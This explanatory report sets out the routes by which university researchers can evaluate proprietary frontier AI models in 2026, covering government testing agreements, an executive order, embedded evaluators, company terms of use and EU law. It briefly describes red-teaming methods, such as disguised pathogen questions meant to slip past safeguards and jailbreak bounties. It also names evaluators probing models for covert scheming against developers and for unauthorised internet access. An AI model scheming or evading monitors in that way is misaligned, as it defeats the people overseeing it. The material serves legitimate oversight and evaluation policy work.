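A university would want to know how far that burden extends. If the company releases a chatbot because it scored well on the university's algorithm, and someone is hurt by following the chatbot's advice, the injured person might sue everyone who had a part in the test. State law often restricts state universities' power to promise payment for unknown future losses, so they commonly ask the other side to limit an indemnity to what state law allows.

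Clause 7.6 covers export control law, which restricts the transfer of certain technologies to foreign countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. This matters because the consortium accepts foreign organisations. Universities often rely on an exemption for fundamental research, but limits on publication can put that exemption at risk. A general scoring program may raise few concerns, but a university should look more closely at test data with detailed answers about weapons.

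### What changed in 2026?

NIST announced the consortium's new name and direction on 29 May 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (91 FR 32007). NIST (2026) told existing members in that notice that they might have to sign amendments to their contracts, but wrote in a press release the same day that they "must sign an amendment".

The only public sources on the 2026 terms are NIST's notice, FAQ, press release and application page. They describe new rules on membership and publicity but don't show whether NIST has rewritten the clauses on ownership, reverse-engineering or publication. An amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract in force, so the original members are probably still bound by any 2023 clauses that NIST hasn't replaced. Organisations that join now sign the current template, which could contain different clauses.

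Admission to the original consortium was selective. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the group had more than 280 members. NIST now screens and verifies every applicant before inviting it to sign. The current FAQ refers to "internal processes and procedures" without listing the criteria, so a rejected university might not know why it was turned down.

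According to the FAQ, the contract must also name everyone who takes part on a member's behalf, including people who help only temporarily or never deal with NIST. A student who joined the university's team halfway through the tests could not begin until NIST had returned a signed amendment naming them. The professor leading the project can sign for the university only if they have the legal authority to bind it, and at most universities that authority belongs to an administrative office.

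NIST may also create separate groups for national-security research. PolicyRisk reports that NIST alone would decide who could participate and that members would have to meet additional security requirements. NIST planned to settle the rules for classified work later. Such groups could let selected universities take part in sensitive research, but it isn't clear how they would fit with the 2023 contract, which excludes national-security testing of specific models.

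The amended contract newly limits members to one public statement, in which a member can fill in its own name, describe the consortium's purpose in NIST's words and refer readers to the two Federal Register notices. The statement must also include a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product or service used. NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" against members that go further, but does not say what action. The announcements that Albany, Buffalo and Texas A&M published in 2024 would break this rule today.

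Members may share information on social media only if it originally came from NIST. The university in the example could repost NIST's press release about the consortium, but not a newspaper's report on the same subject. It could presumably write about its own algorithm, since the restriction concerns statements about the consortium. It couldn't add that the consortium had tested the algorithm and found a problem with long answers.

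NIST also asks members to submit an "external piece", such as an op-ed, before publication so that its staff can "review and clear" it with the public affairs office. The FAQ doesn't limit this request to articles about the consortium, but that is probably what it means, because the question appears among others about publicity for the group. Even so, a professor who wanted to criticise NIST's approach to AI testing would have to decide whether to send the agency a draft first.

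These restrictions also prevent members from making up for the lack of public records by describing the consortium's work themselves.

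## Who can test frontier models before release, and on what terms?

National-security testing of particular AI models happens outside the NIST consortium. CAISI does much of it under separate agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in assessing models' hacking abilities. UK AISI and a few specialist evaluators that the developers choose also test unreleased models. All of these testers depend on the developer's consent.

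### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST didn't say in its announcement which terms had changed. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

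Besides tests of models with weakened safeguards, the agreements support joint research and testing in classified environments. These environments are useful because a realistic test question may itself be secret. For example, an official who knows how a foreign government breaks into power stations couldn't type the details into a company's ordinary chatbot, but could use them on a system cleared for classified work.

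CAISI's own staff may not be able to judge a model's answer, such as whether an attack it proposes on a power station would work. CAISI can then consult the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts it convenes from across the government, who might know. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret, because NIST didn't list them or say how many took place before release. The total may include evaluations of models that CAISI could test without anyone's permission, such as DeepSeek's, whose weights are public. An evaluation could be anything from a few days with one benchmark to months of work by several agencies.

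CAISI's resources limit what it can do with its access. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying that CAISI has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies. Ji thought the new partnerships could help by providing more of both. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton valued CAISI's national-security expertise, which the company's own testers lack.

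The public therefore knows the parties to the agreements, their broad purpose and the general kinds of testing they allow. NIST's announcement leaves out most of the terms that would decide how good a test can be:

- how long CAISI has each model before release
- whether it receives the weights or only sends requests to the company's computers
- whether the developer can read or edit its reports
- what either side must do if a test reveals a serious danger
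- whether CAISI may bring in an outside researcher

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409 creates another route to unreleased models, but only for those with advanced cyber capabilities. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it would harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The full text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For a developer that chooses to take part, the process works like this:

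1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing passes the threshold. If it does, the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and others.
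3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, which get the model early.
5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and later to the public if it wishes.

The 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still comply with the order.

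The government also gains no power to stop a release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control over when they release their models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the agencies define "covered" too narrowly, or the review is too short.

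In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. WilmerHale expects that parts of the order could become part of the rules for selling to the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore prefer to cooperate early.

The order overlaps with CAISI's agreements. NIST announced in May that those agreements already supported classified testing with evaluators from other agencies, though WilmerHale describes classified evaluation by national-security agencies as an addition to them. The order more clearly changes who decides, because the NSA director makes the designation and NIST is only one of several bodies that the responsible departments consult. A company with a CAISI agreement may therefore have to negotiate again over its trade secrets, its weights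 and who else may see the model.

### Can a university be a trusted partner?

The order does not bar universities from becoming trusted partners, but it neither defines the term nor sets criteria. Early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as its example of a partner. An electricity company would have a more obvious claim than a computer science department. A university that runs a hospital, or has a strong record of finding software flaws, might also persuade the government and the developer to accept it as a partner.

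A trusted partner might not be able to do the research it wants. Trusted partners get a model early mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order doesn't guarantee that they can test the model for other dangers or publish their findings.

Researchers who aren't trusted partners may still receive some results. The agencies are to share their benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but no one is entitled to them, and the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Because the benchmark is classified, a researcher would probably need a security clearance to see the results unless the agencies prepared a version for wider use.

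### What has happened since August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework for developers, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, even though it was not classified. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework.

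Officials then met representatives of those companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which also raised concerns about the exclusion of open models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, the government would focus on the models most likely to have new capabilities. But a slightly weaker model whose weights anyone can download may be more useful to a criminal, because its developer can't cut off access.

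Pressure to publish the White House's framework for testing AI models grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. A week later, on 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

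Because of this secrecy, a university that wants to apply as a trusted partner can't find out how to qualify, although the three companies that reviewed the draft know the rules.

### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu criticised the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Her main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside body with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

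The order's text mostly supports her reading. Three departments share the job of developing the benchmark, and the NSA acts for only one of them, so the agency doesn't write the test alone. But the sentence that gives the NSA director the final "determination" directly follows one about setting the threshold, so a lawyer could read the determination as covering the threshold as well as the verdict on each model.

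A classified benchmark could contain an error like the stray solution that CAISI's staff found in Cybench, and far fewer people would have a chance to notice it. If a software fault made one of its tasks impossible, a dangerous model might score below the threshold.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but Liu considers this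 manageable because the centres already work for the department.

This would probably produce better tests. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government, because the NSA belongs to the department that funds and would appoint them. Their engineers could tell the NSA that a task was faulty, but might be reluctant to tell the public that the NSA had ignored them.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. This seems the easier proposal to adopt, since NIST could publish a list of qualifications without revealing anything about the benchmark.

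There is a good case for classifying the benchmark itself, because attackers could learn from published questions which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The Semafor columnist adds that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He concedes that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety in secret.

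These arguments justify hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker reasons to hide the framework, which the government has not classified, or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

### How UK AISI gets access

UK AISI also works with developers' consent. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had access to the model for only a limited period before release and published only some of its findings.

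In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed UK AISI, the US institute, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (copies saved before the model was finished) and the versions it was considering for launch.

Receiving both early and later copies of a model is better than receiving either alone, because the early copies give testers more time and the later ones let them check whether a last-minute change has made the model more dangerous. OpenAI told UK AISI that it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI writes those documents, so it has some control over what readers learn from them about UK AISI's work.

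Both examples are from before 2026, and UK AISI may have negotiated different terms for newer models. But they show that the institute had early access to models from at least two leading American companies, even though the British government did not have the same jurisdiction over them as it would over a British developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers also give private evaluators access to unreleased models. In June 2026, METR (2026) described its terms for testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and answered questions about its safety practices. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

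On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same month to match him. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents.

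Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share even this information when the stakes are high enough.

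OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The four have different jobs:

- Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
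- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will work on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them, as does UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

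| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal exchanges and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
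| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Only authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest people |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require cuts in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything it learned by talking to employees, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR has a similar right to complain publicly if Anthropic cuts too much, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

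In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noted that the company tied the programme to its White House commitments and didn't mention the promise. The terms support his criticism, because an ordinary employee investigating a safety problem can usually follow it to another model or ask colleagues who haven't been approved in advance. Apollo itself described the pilot as a first step towards broader access.

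Rules about talking to staff matter because much of what a company knows about its models isn't written down. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders. Such fear would make an embedded evaluator's work harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

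Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that it will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

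Neither company has named a university among its evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and other organisations it has not named. University researchers may work for or advise the evaluators, but their universities have no formal role in these announcements.

### The external auditor in the White House accord

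On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls for its models, an internal team to check them, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the results. Each also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company's controls and monitoring work, whereas CAISI tests what a model can do. An auditor might ask, for instance, whether an alarm goes off when a model tries to reach the internet without permission, and who responds. A company could pass such an audit with a very dangerous model if it kept the model under control.

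The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency, names no auditors, and sets no detailed standards for their tests. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

In early December the companies and the administration agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common minimum to check against. Board committees are also due to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

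Academics may have little influence on those standards, because the accord leaves the companies to develop them together. The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists AI companies, consumers and religious organisations among the groups the force will work with, but not universities.

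### Where can a university researcher take part?

The most direct way to take part in a government test is to work for the government temporarily. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow staff from a university for a fixed period. CAISI can also involve outsiders in developing test methods. In March 2026 it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). A university could seek a similar partnership, but helping to design a test doesn't bring access to the model.

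| Arrangement | Possible role for a university researcher |
|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Secondee or contractor, if the unpublished terms allow it; named partner for work on methods |
| NSA assessment under Executive Order 14409 | Secondee or contractor with a security clearance, most plausibly from a restricted research centre |
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Named trusted partner in principle, though no public criteria exist |
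| UK AISI's tests | Secondee or contractor, if the developer's terms allow it; named partner in joint studies, without automatic access to unreleased models |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic or OpenAI | Not at all as a university so far; possibly as an employee or contractor of a chosen evaluator |
| External audit under the White House accord | Contractor, if a company hires the university as its auditor |

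A university researcher seconded to the government tests the model as a member of the government's team, under its confidentiality rules. When the secondment ends, the researcher can't take the model back to the university and needs permission to show students what it did.

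## How can academics study proprietary models without a government agreement?

Academics who take no part in a government's tests can still study a proprietary model once the company releases it. Most do so as paying customers. Others apply to the company's research programme for free credit, and European law has begun to open a few more routes. The company has the most control over the first two groups, because it writes their terms of use and can close their accounts.

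To compare the routes, suppose a university team wants to know whether a released model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The team's microbiologists have written 300 questions and plan to ask each one ten times, because a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. A third of the questions are disguised, for instance as requests from a vaccine laboratory, to test whether a simple lie gets past the safeguards.

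### Paying for access like any other customer

The team should submit its 3,000 questions through the API rather than use a script to enter them into a chat website. OpenAI's consumer terms and *Education Terms* both forbid users to extract output automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms restrict data harvesting.

API customers accept a separate contract, and some of its clauses could forbid safety research, most obviously those that protect safeguards. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bans customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so the team should check the current wording. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid even attempting this, so the team could break them by sending its vaccine-laboratory questions even if the model refused every one.

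The list of forbidden uses in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* doesn't mention safeguards, but customers must follow the company's Usage Policy, which prohibits seeking help with biological weapons. Customers must also answer reasonable requests from Anthropic about who they are and how they use the service. The team's plainly worded questions could therefore cause trouble too, even though the team hopes the model will refuse them.

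All three companies ban reverse engineering. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator may be able to infer a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities, which record how likely each possible next word was. Some APIs have returned these figures to ordinary customers. A researcher studying what an API's outputs reveal about the model could therefore breach the contract using only normal requests.

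The companies also forbid customers to build competing models. Some academics train a small model on a commercial model's answers to learn whether undesirable behavior passes from one to the other. A company's lawyer might object to this, even though the academics aren't trying to compete.

Terms of use can also restrict what researchers publish. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use a preview product only for evaluation and testing, and forbid them to show its output to a third party without Google's permission. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its enterprise agent platform. A team that doesn't check the list before testing could find afterwards that it needs Google's permission to publish the model's answers.

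### What happens if the company objects?

Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for lost data or other consequences. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer without warning when reasonably necessary, and commits to helping restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

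The contract also carries a less obvious financial risk. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against third parties' claims that arise from the customers' inputs or from prohibited uses, and the contract's usual cap on liability doesn't apply to this obligation. A professor who clicks "I agree" may have no authority to accept the obligation on the university's behalf, as with the NIST consortium's indemnity clause.

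Companies have acted on clauses like these. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had warned people who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran a bug bounty programme for AI at Mozilla and complained that the warning hindered his safety work.

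Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Academics regularly publish attacks on commercial models, so companies don't enforce the rules against everyone. But researchers who read the terms and choose a safer topic leave no public record, so a count of suspensions would miss much of the rules' effect.

Even if nobody objects, ordinary access restricts what the team can conclude. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. The team can also test only the version sold to the public, whereas CAISI often gets one with weaker safeguards. If the model refuses all 3,000 questions, the team won't know what it could do without its safeguards.

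### Company research programmes

Programmes for outside researchers reduce the cost of access but add little to what researchers can access. The terms below come from OpenAI's programme page and *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
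| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Academics, including staff and PhD students |
| What they get | Up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for a year | $1,000 of API credit, and rarely more | API credit of an unstated amount, plus higher rate limits |
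| Models | Publicly available models | Standard public models | Models on the Gemini API |
| Access to internals | None offered | None offered | None offered |
| Publication | Applicants should read the company's sharing and publication policy | No condition stated | No condition stated |
| Who decides | OpenAI, four times a year | Anthropic, once a month | Google, once a month |

How much testing a $1,000 credit covers depends on the test. If the team's 3,000 questions cost ten cents each, the total would be $300. But if each run had an AI agent plan a laboratory project over several hours and cost $20, the credit would pay for only 50 runs. Google's higher rate limits could help with the first kind of test, where the difficulty is asking thousands of questions in a reasonable time.

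The wait for credit is another difficulty. A team that applied to OpenAI in January would wait until the March review, then another month or more for the credit to arrive. By then the company might have replaced the model the team wanted to test. OpenAI also ties the credit to the researcher's institution, so a postdoc who moves to another university must apply again.

OpenAI's programme lists misuse, red teaming and interpretability among its topics of interest, but it offers only credit for the public API. Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. A researcher who won a grant for that topic would have to infer those workings from outside, under a contract that bans reverse engineering.

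Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't explain its rejections. It reserves unreleased models for a small number of testing partnerships outside the programme. Researchers can separately request access to certain retired models at the normal price, which could help them repeat old experiments.

The most important condition for the biology team is that the programmes give no general permission to break the usage rules. Anthropic states this explicitly even for red teaming, and its enforcement staff will act once an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations. Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to share a single organisation account. If the biology team shared an account, its questions could cause colleagues on unrelated projects to lose access, so it should ask for a separate one.

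Anthropic offers two ways around the problem. In one, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. If the company approves, it labels the researcher's account as exempt. This shows that Anthropic can let a red-teamer work undisturbed when it wants to, but the exemption goes to people it already knows, who may find it harder to criticise the company.

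Academics can also enter a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. Bounties suit someone who wants to find one way past a safeguard. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions, but it selected the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Such a bounty would suit the biology team poorly, because the team wants to measure how often the model gives dangerous help and publish the result. Google pays up to $30,000 for a serious flaw in its AI products, according to heise online's *Google*, but it has said that it prefers users to report harmful content through the product itself.

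OpenAI's programme rules have no comparable exemption, but a researcher who loses access can appeal. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, an automated summary, reports that Google can make exceptions to its policy for educational or scientific purposes. These exceptions are at Google's discretion, so the team should ask for one in writing before it starts.

Two other programmes are meant to support scientific work rather than safety evaluation. Anthropic (2026) gives credits to scientists who apply AI to their research, particularly in biology. OpenAI has a free ChatGPT programme for academics, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. A team that used either programme to ask about pathogens would be testing the company's safeguards on an account meant for another purpose.

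### Safe harbour for good-faith research

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers, one legal and one technical. More than 100 researchers and others signed an accompanying open letter.

Under the legal promise, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting weaknesses. Under the technical promise, it agrees not to suspend their accounts. A company could keep the first promise and still break the second. Suppose the biology team gets the model to describe how to make a virus more infectious. The team may feel safe from a lawsuit, but if the company closes its account, it can't finish the test or check whether a later version still gives the answer.

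The proposal borrows from computer security. Many software companies publish rules on which systems people may probe for flaws, how to report what they find, and how long to wait before publishing. The companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow these rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

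That approach only partly fits AI. A security researcher can often buy a copy of the software and attack it on their own computer, whereas someone testing a proprietary model needs the company to keep providing access. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a law against breaking digital locks. One reason was that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

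Companies have done more to protect researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions. By the time Longpre and colleagues published, several large developers offered some legal protection for security research. OpenAI had extended its protection to some academic work on model safety, though the paper found the scope unclear. Anthropic's March 2026 programme rules still give no exemption from account suspension without internal approval, and OpenAI still offers an appeal after a suspension. The nearest thing to a joint commitment is in the EU's Code of Practice, described below.

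The main objection to safe harbour is that a criminal could claim it. Someone who wanted instructions for making a pathogen could say they were testing the model, and a company that had promised not to close researchers' accounts would have to keep serving them. Longpre and colleagues answered that an independent body, such as a university or a national research facility, could vet researchers first. The company would know who the researchers were, but wouldn't choose them and couldn't turn away a critic.

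Vetting by a university committee is a good way to keep out impostors, since few criminals would submit their names and research plans. It's less complete for biology, because confirming that the team's leader is a real microbiologist doesn't stop a careless student from leaving 50 dangerous answers on a shared drive. A university also has a reason to approve its own staff, so a company would have better grounds for agreeing if an outside committee checked storage and publication plans as well as identities.

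Later proposals have kept the idea of safe harbours and added conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends them only for auditors and researchers who follow established best practice, and seeks to avoid cases where someone is harmed and nobody is liable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports safe harbours for outside evaluators. The state's governor had asked for that report, but SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed three months after its publication, protects whistleblowers inside companies and includes no safe harbour for outside researchers.

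### Access under the EU AI Act

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent, a power neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. It can do so when the documents it has requested don't settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

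The Commission may appoint experts to carry out an evaluation, including members of a scientific panel that advises it. The experts must have the right knowledge and be independent of AI developers. An academic could therefore be appointed, but can't start an evaluation or demand access for their own project.

Universities can also compete for contracts. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including one part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A biology department with a good set of test questions could plausibly join a bidding team.

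### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to the Code agree to bring in independent external evaluators before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't explain what this means in practice, and they propose three levels of access.

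The Code's provisions on models already on the market are more useful to the biology team. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning, evaluators should see that too. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They needn't do any of this for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed.

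The Code also contains a safe harbour. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, for testing models or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings as a threat.

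On paper, the Code's promise is much better than anything in the company programmes. But it still gives academics only a chance of selection, because the company sets the criteria and picks from the applicants. A rejected team could complain to the Commission's AI Office, but the Code doesn't entitle the team to a place. The promise's value depends on how many evaluators the companies accept and whether they accept any whose findings are likely to embarrass them.

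### State audit laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Academics can read these disclosures, but the law does not give them access to the models. An earlier draft also required annual audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

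California legislators have also considered a register of AI auditors in a 2025 bill, AB 1405. A register might help a university show that it was qualified, but it would not oblige any company to hire the university or give it access to a model.

Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. The developer would hire the auditor. Such a law would give academics a chance of being appointed, but large audit firms would have an advantage because an audit covers a company's procedures as well as its models. An academic specialist, such as a microbiologist, would be more likely to join an auditor's team than to lead one.

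### What a right of access could look like

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a right. It covers data held by very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose a researcher wants to study whether a video platform recommends self-harm material to teenagers. Under Article 40, the process has four main steps:

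1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed their funding and can protect the data.
3. If the researcher passes, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object, for instance because the data would reveal trade secrets, but it must then suggest another way to meet the request.
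4. The researcher makes the results public free of charge.

The regulator does the vetting that Longpre and colleagues wanted an independent body to do, and the platform can't refuse a researcher merely because it expects bad publicity. But the arrangement doesn't help the biology team, because it covers information about risks on platforms and doesn't entitle anyone to run new tests on a proprietary model.

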